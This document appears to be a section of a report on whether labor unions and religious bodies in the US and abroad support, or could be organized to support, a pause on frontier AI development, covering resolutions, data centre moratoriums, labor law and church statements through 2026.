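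Other unions want a say before a new system arrives. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution that the American Federation of Teachers adopted on July 18, 2026, calls for an enforceable right to negotiate over how employers choose, buy and monitor AI. It also commits the union to defending members who refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer adopts without consulting them. In August 2026, AFSCME, the main union of state and local government workers, considered a similar proposal, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, which would have unions press for AI to count as a subject on which public employers must bargain.

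Unions abroad ask for much the same. In April 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft bill that would make employers consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions such as hiring and firing, and give workers the right to human review of those decisions. In 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted employers to reach an agreement with staff before introducing any AI.

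American unions have also turned to state legislatures. In September 2024 California passed a law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, that voids vague contract terms that let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital replica. The state's unions then got the legislature to pass a "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to have a person review automated decisions to fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

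In spring 2026, 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO and several large unions, wrote to Congress asking for a federal law that protects workers and leaves states free to go further (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The letter does not mention a pause, but the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, later added its name.

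These demands all concern how AI is used, except for the writers' attempt to ban training on their scripts. A company could meet them all and still train a more powerful model. Strict workplace rules might reduce employers' spending on AI and so leave less money for new models, but that side effect would probably be small.

### The AFL-CIO's agenda, October 2025 to June 2026

The AFL-CIO, which then had 63 unions and nearly 15 million members, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. According to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, the federation wanted human review of automated decisions and a ban on using AI surveillance to punish workers or break unions. It also asked for retraining and for intellectual property rights for creative workers.

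Some of the language at the launch was as dire as PauseAI's. Lorena Gonzalez, president of California's labor federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" in a statement published by the AFL-CIO. But she was endorsing a set of rules for employers and governments.

In April 2026 the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, and the heads of the auto workers' union and both big teachers' unions joined Bernie Sanders at a press conference in Washington, according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Sanders was promoting the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March. It would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. A separate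 bill, which Sanders proposed with Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development itself.

Not all the union leaders on the platform were there to support the moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two, from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly wanted a slowdown. Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, later said, "We did not call for the moratorium," and that her union was deferring to the AFL-CIO.

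The AFL-CIO set its position on AI at its June convention in Minneapolis, where delegates easily passed a resolution, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The text, *Resolution 7* (2026), comes closest to a limit on frontier AI where it puts working people in charge of deciding "how and whether AI and other advanced technologies are developed and deployed". "Whether" could cover refusing to build a model, but the eight principles that follow give workers no way to refuse. The nearest is a call for "worker voice" in AI research and development, which would give workers a say in that work but no power to stop it.

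The delegates demanded that companies build and run data centers with union labor, pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and disclose more about their plans. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and helps run the federation's state AI task force, told Axios that she opposed a moratorium because "we can build data centers responsibly". Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short and wanted every union to meet and work out something better.

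### The nurses' version of a pause

National Nurses United had taken a position two months before the convention. Its lobbying sheet, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the bill as "a pause on A.I. development". Data centre construction could resume once national safeguards ensured, among other things, that AI was "safe and effective" and that companies could not release products that threaten "the future of humanity". In July the union and a local of the United Electrical Workers also asked for a statewide data centre moratorium in North Carolina.

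A data centre moratorium would limit frontier AI only indirectly. Companies could still train models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad, and better methods would let them do more with the same machines. The moratorium is still relevant to a pause campaign because it is the only limit on the growth of AI that several American unions or their leaders have publicly supported.

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, traces the nurses' early opposition to software that nobody called AI at the time. In 2004 the hospital group Kaiser Permanente introduced electronic health records in California. Such systems came to estimate staffing needs and discharge times, which nurses and other staff had previously judged themselves. The union had therefore been contesting algorithms for almost twenty years when ChatGPT appeared. It accepts that some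 AI tools might help nurses.

The phrase "safe and effective" also comes from the regulation of medicines. Nurses already work under the rule that a manufacturer has to prove a drug safe before selling it, so applying the same rule to AI would come more easily to them than to electricians.

### Why most unions stop at the workplace

Union members elect officers to look after pay and jobs, and fund that work with their dues. American unions also have a legal duty to represent everyone in a workplace fairly, including people who disagree with the union's politics. An officer who spends a year on frontier AI while the contract runs out will have trouble getting re-elected.

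Unions' main weapon is the strike, and the law limits what they can strike over. Private employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. A hospital therefore has to negotiate over what new software does to nurses' jobs. But it can refuse to discuss whether OpenAI should train a larger model, and the nurses cannot lawfully strike to make it agree.

Unions also can't easily put pressure on an AI company through its customers. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 bans most secondary strikes and boycotts, in which workers press one company to stop dealing with another. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to unload Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, and two years later the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though their motive was political. Nurses who struck to make their hospital drop OpenAI until it stopped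 training new models would run into the same problem. Most union contracts also forbid strikes while they are in force, and most states forbid public employees to strike at all. In Britain, too, a strike must concern a dispute with the strikers' own employer.

The law is why nurses won't shut hospitals to demand a pause, but it doesn't stop a union from endorsing a bill, paying for buses or asking members to march on a Saturday. It therefore can't explain why so few unions have endorsed a pause.

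Jobs in data centre construction explain more. Data centres made up only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to a June 2026 government report cited by Bloomberg Law. But *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that they accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July. Without them, private nonresidential spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. The boom has brought longer hours and hundreds of new apprentices to one electricians' local in Northern Virginia. Building workers depend on their union to find them the next job, so a moratorium could put some of them on unemployment benefits within weeks.

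Some unions have fought for the work of building data centres. In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its members, who number about 900,000, to lobby Congress against any ban on data centre construction. Fortune (2026) reported that union members in Joliet, Illinois, sat in the front row of a council meeting with signs asking for a vote for union jobs, and that one resident complained that they had bullied people. A Pennsylvania state senator told Fortune that her bill to regulate data centres had struggled to win over fellow Democrats because it had to compete with a weaker bill that unions preferred.

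Electricians have leverage like that of Montgomery's bus riders, because companies cannot train frontier models without the buildings electricians wire. But wiring those buildings is also paid work for electricians, so the workers best placed to slow AI by refusing to work are among those with the most to lose from doing so.

Some unions also have agreements with the AI companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and a labor agreement for a large OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan in April. The AFT runs a National Academy for AI Instruction, which opened in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten describes it as a place where educators learn to use AI safely. In *The Race Around AI*, she writes that she is not calling for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of the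 Chromebooks".

It is hard to tell whether the money has influenced the AFT's position. The union might oppose a moratorium even without it, since many teachers use AI and the union had reason to defer to the AFL-CIO. Despite the partnership, Weingarten said in September 2026 that warnings of AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. The AFT also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. But it ran a training centre with three AI companies, and endorsing a halt to their main business would make that relationship awkward.

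Mills Rodrigo points out that AI companies' high valuations are holding up the stock market, on which many workers' savings depend. A pause that brought share prices down would hurt even union members who don't work on data centres.

### How a pause resolution would reach the AFL-CIO

A member of a public employees' union in Oregon who wanted the AFL-CIO to endorse a pause would start by writing a resolution and persuading her local to pass it. Her officers could keep it off the agenda, or members could vote it down at a poorly attended meeting.

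The local's delegates would then submit the resolution to the national union's convention. Members in Oregon and Pennsylvania took this route with AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), which asked the union to consider backing state and local bans on new data centres until officials had studied their effects. The resolution called for this support only "as appropriate".

A committee usually sees a resolution before the convention delegates do. AFT (2026) divided the proposals for its July convention among committees, each with a chair and a secretary. A committee can recommend a resolution, oppose it, or merge it with a milder one. Merging is often the easiest way to stop a resolution because nobody has to vote against it.

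If the national union adopted the pause resolution, it could immediately endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, write to its members and send staff to a march without anyone else's permission. Taking the resolution to the AFL-CIO would bring in other unions, but it would meet its most determined opponents there.

A city labor council can also submit resolutions to the AFL-CIO. The New York City Central Labor Council wrote one honoring the workers of September 11th, an easy resolution to support, and delegates in Minneapolis adopted it unanimously. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists 19 resolutions, numbered as high as 41. The missing numbers suggest that more than half of the proposals were merged, withdrawn, sent elsewhere or defeated.

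Resolution 7 came from the Executive Council, which governs the federation between conventions and includes leaders of the building trades unions. In a roll-call vote, each national union's votes depend on how many members it pays dues for, while a city labor council has one vote. The building trades claim more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, so they could have at most about a fifth of the votes and could not defeat a pause resolution alone. They would not need to, because the federation depends on its unions' dues and any union can leave. Its leaders would hesitate to bring a vote that the building trades would regard as an attack on their members' jobs.

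Ideas also pass from the national level to the states. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026), which was before the council in July 2026, opens with lines that closely follow those of the national resolution passed a month earlier. A member who wants something stronger may find that her state federation has already borrowed the milder national text.

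The timing of conventions is another obstacle. According to Fortune (2026), the AFL-CIO holds its convention every four years, so the next should be in 2030. AFSCME held its convention two months after the AFL-CIO's, too late to influence it. In the 1980s the AFL-CIO met every two years, so it could endorse the nuclear freeze a year after refusing to back California's referendum. Its Executive Council could endorse an AI pause before the next convention, but only if the leaders of the member unions had largely agreed.

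### Would unions carry a pause or trade it away?

Unions have a lot to offer a pause campaign. If one in a thousand AFL-CIO members came to a march, nearly 15,000 people would attend, about fifteen times as many as at the largest AI pause rally on record. Unions also have staff, halls and officers who know how to run a meeting, and many of their members fear that AI will replace them.

Unions also take positions on matters far from the workplace. Twenty-five national unions supported the nuclear freeze. In 2026 the AFL-CIO backed diplomacy and ceasefires, and it endorsed the AFT's boycott of the retailer Target, partly over the company's stance on immigration enforcement. But the federation now talks about China as a competitor. The left-wing paper People's World complained, in *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement*, that one of the convention's resolutions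 spoke of "zero-sum competition". Delegates who think that way may be reluctant to halt American AI companies unless China agrees to stop too.

National Nurses United has shown that a union can get people into the street over AI. In August 2023 it expected around 200 nurses at a Los Angeles march for the striking writers and actors (National Nurses United, *Nurses stand with striking writers, actors in fight against AI*). In 2026 hundreds of nurses, joined by patients and other supporters, stopped traffic in eight cities to demand that hospitals and politicians cut ties with the data company Palantir (National Nurses United, *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'*, 2026).

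The Palantir protest was closely tied to the nurses' own jobs, because hospitals use the company's software for staffing and scheduling. In its lobbying sheet, the union puts Palantir's share of American hospital beds at 21%, a figure that traces back to a tweet by a Palantir executive. In October the nurses' union was the only union among the partners Irreplaceable listed for its walkout, and few people turned up outside OpenAI's office. Nurses may be more willing to block traffic over software that affects their shifts than to rally over new AI models.

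It is reasonable to fear that unions would give up a pause in return for something else. At the April event, the auto workers' president, Shawn Fain, wanted the working class to get its "fair share" of AI's profits, and he has pressed for a 32-hour week, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. The AFT wants a "tech tax" on AI profits and data centres to pay for schools, pensions and retraining. The profit share and the tax both depend on AI companies making a great deal of money. A union that won such a tax would then have some interest in the companies' growth.

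The AFL-CIO's climate policy suggests how it might respond to pressure on AI. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education network at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the federation eventually found a way to handle its unions' dispute over climate. Resolution 7 reflects the resulting compromise, with delegates supporting the Paris Agreement and clean energy while promising to protect fossil fuel jobs. A similar compromise on AI would probably call for strong safety rules and union-built data centres, and require few companies to stop anything.

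A union that trades in this way may be doing its job. A writer who keeps her career because of the 2023 contract has little reason to regret that the guild failed to change how AI companies train models. A union also gives up nothing in bargaining when it endorses a bill in Congress, because employers have no part in the vote. The risk is that AI companies and politicians can offer unions benefits such as construction contracts, training money and seats on advisory boards.

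### When a union moves

The positions some unions have taken on data centres suggest what would lead other unions to support a limit on AI development. The table shows these positions as Bloomberg Law and Mills Rodrigo reported them.

| Union | Members' stake in AI | Position on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Hospital software that directs or replaces their work | Endorsed the federal moratorium |
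| American Association of University Professors | AI in teaching and research | Endorsed the federal moratorium |
| Office and Professional Employees | Office jobs that AI might take | President opposes new construction |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Monitoring and possible job losses | President wants a slowdown |
| American Federation of Teachers | AI in schools, and a training academy with AI companies | Does not support a moratorium |
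| IBEW | Data centre construction jobs | Lobbies against a moratorium |

*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists the flight attendants among the moratorium's backers, but Bloomberg Law found in June that they had not formally endorsed it.

The unions and leaders in favor represent members whose work AI threatens, and few of those members build AI for a living. The professors' union belongs to the AFT but endorsed the moratorium without it, which shows that a union can act without its parent body. Having a bill to endorse probably helped, because union lobbyists are used to working on legislation.

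These conditions do not guarantee that a union will back a moratorium. The Communications Workers of America represents call centre workers, who are about as exposed to AI as anyone, and it signed the spring letter to Congress. Yet neither Arria nor Bloomberg Law names it as a backer of the moratorium. The nurses had also long objected to hospital software and, after Montefiore, had reason to doubt that a contract would protect them. Other unions may lose faith in contracts as more employers test them. They could then become more willing to support a limit on AI itself, but they could just as well ask for stronger contracts.

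The building trades would need a different reason to support a pause. During the nuclear freeze campaign, William Winpisinger led the machinists' union, many of whose members built weapons. He supported a freeze and wanted the government to plan for moving weapons workers into civilian production. A pause bill could do something similar for electricians by funding the power grid work that Resolution 7 already calls for. The grid jobs would have to pay comparable wages and start at about the time the data centre jobs stopped, and electricians would have to believe that Congress would fund them.

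## 2020–2026: churches and other faith bodies on AI

Most churches would lose much less from a pause than the electricians' union would, because churches don't wire data centres or bargain with employers. Faith bodies have also published a good deal about AI, but very little of it calls for a halt to the development of more capable systems. None of the large bodies appears to have brought members to a pause protest.

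A faith body can commit itself to a position at four levels:

1. A leader makes a statement.
2. Delegates to a denomination's convention or assembly pass a resolution.
3. Clergy and lay teachers bring the subject into congregations.
4. Congregations bring members to a protest.

The levels measure how far a position has spread inside a religion, whatever the position is. A church could teach the ethical use of chatbots in every parish and still have no view on a pause. A religion can also reach the levels out of order, since a pastor can preach about AI without waiting for a resolution.

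### From the Rome Call to Pope Leo

In February 2020 the Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge to follow principles such as accountability, inclusiveness, impartiality and privacy. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce have signed it, according to Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*. A company could keep the pledge and still build larger models. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, which gives moral guidance on AI in work, health care, education and war. Mobley (2025), in *AI: Christian Churches Respond*, judged it the most comprehensive document from any Christian group at the time. *Antiqua et nova* predicts both great good and great harm from AI.

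Pope Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter of about 40,000 words, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the letter on industrial labor that founded modern Catholic social teaching. He asks the world to "disarm" AI. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he means dropping the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not rejecting AI. He also wants robust regulation.

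Pope Leo has probably come closer to endorsing a pause than the head of any other large religious body. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, noted that Leo had been talking about one long before the alarm of September 2026. Later that month, Leo told journalists that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that the Vatican wanted to keep AI from reaching a point where it "could destroy humanity". But he also said he was not in panic mode and slept at night, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026).

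On October 30, Leo spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The audience would probably have welcomed a call for a halt, but he said the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. Such institutions might one day order a pause, but his speech doesn't give parishioners grounds to march for one.

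In October, American bishops warned that governments could use AI to watch and persecute religious groups, according to EWTN News' *Ahead of Religious Freedom Day, U.S. bishops call for ethical AI* (2026). In a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, their predecessors had asked for an immediate halt.

Some Catholic teaching on the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) has begun. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales offers a Vatican video and infographics on its page about the encyclical, and the Irish parish of Rahan has posted a passage from it online. Parishes could use these materials in a class, but it is hard to tell how many have held one.

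### Evangelicals

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, published a statement of principles on AI in 2019, which more than 70 evangelical leaders signed. In 2023, delegates to the annual meeting approved a resolution asking for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. The resolution also called for human dignity to be central to any regulation. The commission's former president, writing in The Christian Post (2023), said the vote was overwhelming, but that such resolutions show where the consensus lies and do not bind any Southern Baptist.

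The convention's leaders have since given more attention to how pastors use AI. In April 2026 a group of pastors, professors and officials drafted the Brentwood Statement on AI and Christian Ministry. Its main author hoped churches would "critically engage these tools, not uncritically embrace nor reject them", according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). The statement helps ministers decide whether to let a chatbot draft a sermon, but offers little to those who think the next model could be catastrophic.

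Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, backed a joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome in late 2025. The signers want AI to stay within ethical limits and under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. At a later summit in Athens, they started Moral Compass, a project to train religious leaders in AI ethics, the National Association of Evangelicals reported. If the training succeeds, it could bring the subject into congregations, though as a lesson in ethics.

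### Mainline Protestants, Jews and Muslims

The older, "mainline" American Protestant churches backed the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, but they have mostly written reports about AI. Mobley found that in December 2025 the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America worried about how hard it is to regulate such a fast-changing technology. The Episcopal Church had a task force on AI and intellectual property, and the United Methodists were broadly positive about AI.

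The Presbyterian Church (USA) came closest to arguing for a pause. Its 2024 report on technology barely mentions AI, but it discusses at length the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from something that may do serious harm until they understand it better. Presbyterians who want their church to support a pause could start from that principle.

Leaders from these four denominations, which have more than 44,000 congregations and 12 million members (Deseret News, 2026), met in Nashville in August 2026. The summit drew 165 people in person and 402 online, according to United Methodist News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026). Even if each attendee came from a different congregation, they would represent about 1.3% of the congregations. Speakers warned of disaster, and one argued that an AI takeover was not inevitable, but much of the talk that Deseret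 News reported was about prayer, sermon writing and how people grow in faith. A pastor from rural Iowa described building an app in 45 minutes to take his youth group's taco orders.

Jewish and Muslim bodies have worked mainly through the Vatican's pledge, the Rome Call. In January 2023 it was signed by a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and by the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organization led by the scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah. The pledge's backers met in Hiroshima in 2024, where Rabbi Ari Berman had lunch with a Shinto priest, a Zen monk and a Muslim leader from Singapore, as he recalls in *The Future of Ethics in AI* (2024). The signatures commit leaders to ethical principles but require nothing of synagogues or mosques. Judaism and Islam also have no single authority that could speak for all their members as the pope does for Catholics.

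| Body | What it asks for on AI | Furthest level reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | Regulation and oversight; the pope has also spoken of a pause | Some teaching material in parishes |
| Southern Baptist Convention | Careful use, with dignity central to regulation | Resolution, plus guidance for ministry |
| National Association of Evangelicals | Ethical limits and human control | Leader's statement, with training planned |
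| Four mainline denominations | Ethical use, with some concern for regulation | Official reports and training for leaders |
| Chief Rabbinate of Israel | Ethical principles | Leader's statement |
| Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace | Ethical principles | Leader's statement |

Individual congregations may have gone further than their denominations. On a pause itself, the table would be almost empty.

Faith leaders have been much bolder about weapons. In April 2026, twenty of them asked Congress to limit military AI, writing that the decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine", according to Axios (2026). In July, signers of a Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons also insisted on human control over questions of life and death. Religious leaders are evidently willing to ask for a firm prohibition when a use of AI breaks a rule their members already know, but there is no such rule about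 how capable a computer may be.

### Why statements seldom reach the pews

Statements on AI from church leaders in Rome or Nashville give ordinary congregations little to do. In the 1980s a church could hold a vigil or send members to a town meeting. With AI, the local question is usually whether the church should use it, and a committee can spend months on that. Deseret News (2025) cited a survey finding that most churches had no clear policy or theological guidelines on using AI. In 2026 Lifeway, the Southern Baptists' publishing house, found that 18% of American Protestant pastors were deliberately avoiding AI and another 20% were ignoring it. Pastors who ignore AI are presumably unlikely to preach on whether to halt it, though the survey did not cover this.

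Clergy still protest when there is a specific place to do it. In July 2026, more than 100 clergy from across the country gathered at Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in Newark, after the deaths that Jenkins (2026) describes in *Amid ICE killings, more than 100 clergy from across the US*. They had a building to gather at, named victims and, in many cases, immigrants in their own congregations. A similar local target might bring them out over AI, but this is conjecture, though the Dutch peace marchers also had a local target.

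Believers also disagree about what AI threatens. At Nashville a Lutheran speaker, Jace Martinez, praised "holy inefficiency", the slow and difficult work through which he thinks God forms people. He worries that machines will do that work. Adolphus Lacey, a black pastor, fears that his community will be shut out, and he urges black churches to take part in developing AI in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter* (Lacey, 2026). *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (DeLashmutt, 2026) adds that resisting AI can be a luxury for churches with inherited wealth. A halt would do little to ease Martinez's worry, because existing chatbots can already write sermons, and it might make Lacey's worse if his members have not yet shared in the benefits. Lacey is only one pastor, but his advice runs against what campaigners who hope to repeat Montgomery want from black churches.

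End-times belief also makes it harder to predict how churches will respond to AI. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, recently preached that "AI wants to be God" and linked it to the Book of Revelation. A congregation that hears this may want AI stopped, or it may conclude that prophecy is being fulfilled and that Congress cannot prevent it. No good evidence shows which reaction is more common.

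Party politics may have kept pastors quiet about AI, though this is conjecture. Most white evangelicals vote Republican, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his plan for AI was "to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. Southern Baptists were already fighting over women pastors, diversity and immigration when they met in June, as Smietana (2026) reported in *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis*. Some interfaith groups have moved toward the administration. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026) found that Trump's order promoting American leadership in AI matched the concerns of religious leaders. But more than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so a pastor would risk less by raising it than by raising immigration.

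The effect of faith bodies' ties to AI companies is hard to judge, though the ties themselves are easy to document. Church officials have met Silicon Valley executives for almost a decade in the Minerva Dialogues, according to the US bishops' conference page *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch. Anthropic consulted about 15 religious thinkers in March 2026 on how its chatbot should behave, and a wider group in April. That spring, Anthropic and OpenAI joined faith leaders in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, reported in the Associated Press article *Religion Emerges as Unlikely Guide in Push for Ethical AI* (2026).

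Critics call such meetings "ethics washing", a way for a company to benefit from religion's good reputation. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended, thought Anthropic was sincere. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, would rather judge companies by what they do than by what they intend. Both could be right, and nothing suggests that a company has bought a church's silence on a pause. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown. The meetings may have had a subtler effect by inviting religious people to improve the models. Waleed Kadous, who developed a chatbot for Muslims, complains in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that secular humanism has influenced AI companies far more than religion has. Someone with that complaint wants more influence over the companies, which a halt would not give him.

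Falling attendance limits how many people churches can reach. Southern Baptist membership fell by 3% from 2024 to 2025, after nearly two decades of decline, according to Bible Gateway (2026). Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* (2025) reported that in the Philadelphia area, where most adults identify as Christian, more than half seldom or never go to services. But falling attendance can't explain why the people who do come hear so little about a pause. If one in a hundred mainline congregations sent ten people to a march, it would draw 4,400 people, more than four times as many as the largest pause rally on record.

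### The case for churches as carriers

The usual argument for involving churches is their moral authority, and the pope is the best example. After the July meeting in Rome, the Nobel physicist Brian Schmidt said, "I might reach a million people. But the Pope can reach 2 billion", according to Religion Watch's *On/File*. But reaching people falls far short of persuading them to act. *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), an essay on the encyclical, points out that the encyclical lacks the force of a papal bull and that Leo relied on "words and words alone". American Catholics have ignored popes before, for instance on contraception.

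A better argument for involving churches is that congregations meet every week, whether or not AI is in the news, while a pause group has to find new members whenever interest in AI fades.

Churches also reach people of both parties much better than any union or environmental group does. Southern Baptists and Episcopalians rarely lobby for the same bill, so a congressman would notice if they did. Their reach is more uneven across borders. The Catholic Church has parishes in nearly every country, but the Chinese government supervises churches closely, so they can't campaign in China, where an international pause would most need support.

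Lifeway found that 61% of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. That concern is different from fear of extinction, but a pastor could start from it. Hutchinson's sermon in Orangeburg, South Carolina, answered questions from his congregation of about 150. He told Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, that in some fifty years of preaching he had heard more anxiety about AI than about war or the economy. Montgomery's ministers also acted because their members had acted first. One church is thin evidence of a trend, but pause campaigners should look for signs like this.

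Churches seem likelier than unions to carry pause protest, mainly because so few of their members would lose work in a pause. They are further from doing so, however, because several unions have at least endorsed a data centre moratorium.

### One congregation, from a class to a bus

In a hypothetical Lutheran congregation of 300, a retired teacher who has run the adult class for years asks the pastor for six Sundays on AI. She isn't an AI expert, but people trust her, and the pastor agrees. Churches in the San Francisco area have already held six-week courses on how to engage with AI as a Christian, according to Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley*.

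Thirty people come to the first session. She begins with what they have seen, such as a scam call in a grandson's voice or a daughter's lost job. By the fourth week they are reading scientists' warnings alongside their denomination's own report. In the fifth, an electrician from the congregation explains what a halt to data centres would do to his family, and a nurse talks about medicines that AI might help discover. Anyone who still wants a pause after that has heard the best objections to it from people they like.

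Eight members of the class then draft a one-page resolution supporting the Sanders and Casar bill. American law lets a church support a bill if lobbying is a small part of what it does, but a church may not endorse a candidate. The church council puts the resolution on the agenda for the spring meeting, where members vote. A pastor would have reason to want a clear majority, because the electrician might leave the church if the resolution passed by only 52 to 48.

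The vote won't bring anyone to a march unless the class members also pass round a sign-up sheet and ask their friends by name. Meanwhile, a few of them can visit their representative's local office in a lunch hour and report back to the congregation, which can pray about the visit. If 15 people sign up for the march, they will fill less than a third of a bus, so the pastor also has to call colleagues at two or three neighboring churches.

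All this would take about six months, too slow for a pause group that needs a crowd in three weeks. A Baptist church might move faster. A Catholic parish would not vote, since the priest decides and the bishop can overrule him. But the priest could teach directly from the encyclical. The Lutherans could also send their resolution to the regional synod's assembly, where delegates from many congregations would vote on it.

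Outside campaigners could supply a speaker and a date for the march, but they could not easily convene the class themselves. At the national level, people are already connecting clergy with those who work on AI. Green sits on the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, advised Anthropic, spoke at Nashville and has said that company insiders' calls for a slowdown deserve respect, which makes him a broker between church leaders and the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute's project on traditional religions brought clergy and computer scientists together in Washington in June (Vish and Khan, 2026, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*). San Francisco clergy held their own meeting on AI in October, closed to the press (Pho, 2026, *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons*). A minister who left any of these meetings wanting a pause would still need someone in the home congregation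 to organize a meeting there.

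## 2025–2026: whether to join existing organizations or build a separate movement

Many people who work on AI safety have few ties to churches or unions, and they disagree about whether to build them. Some want campaigners to go into unions, churches and town halls and accept the concerns people raise there. PauseAI prefers a separate movement that keeps to one demand. Other supporters value groups like PauseAI mainly because a disaster might suddenly mobilize many people, whom these groups could then lead. Some critics think a mass movement would do more harm than good.

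### Entering unions, churches and town halls

People who favor joining existing organizations often cite the defeat of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It applied only to very large AI models and would have required their developers to have safety plans, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Several AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. These campaigners reason that if companies will fight even a mild bill, moderation gains nothing without broad public support. But the bill's progress could also suggest that moderation helps, since SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law, and no pause bill has got nearly that far.

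In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Campaigners who want to join existing organizations therefore accept allies who have other concerns about AI. They see the concentration of wealth and power as the best common ground, because someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still object to a few billionaires deciding how to build it. Waging Nonviolence (2025) similarly called for a movement that would link the Hollywood writers' strike to walkouts by tech workers, and wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings of existential risk.

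Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the "symptoms" that will bring people to protests. He thinks rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring out even hundreds. If the reported attendance of 1,000 is right, PauseAI's November rally suggests he was too pessimistic, though it is unclear how many people came because they were worried about extinction.

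The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition is an early attempt at this approach. Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony and an experienced organizer for other causes, founded it in 2026. By mid-year, its members included Carnegie Mellon's effective altruism chapter, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. In an April article for PublicSource, Blair called for federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI. He wanted a mass movement on the scale of the one for nuclear disarmament, and thought Pittsburgh was a good place to start because its leaders were promoting it as an AI hub.

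If 5% of those 2,000 union members came to a protest, that would be 100 people, about four times as many as stood outside OpenAI's office in October. But the coalition has shown little public sign of holding a protest or gaining members since April. It may have been meeting officials quietly.

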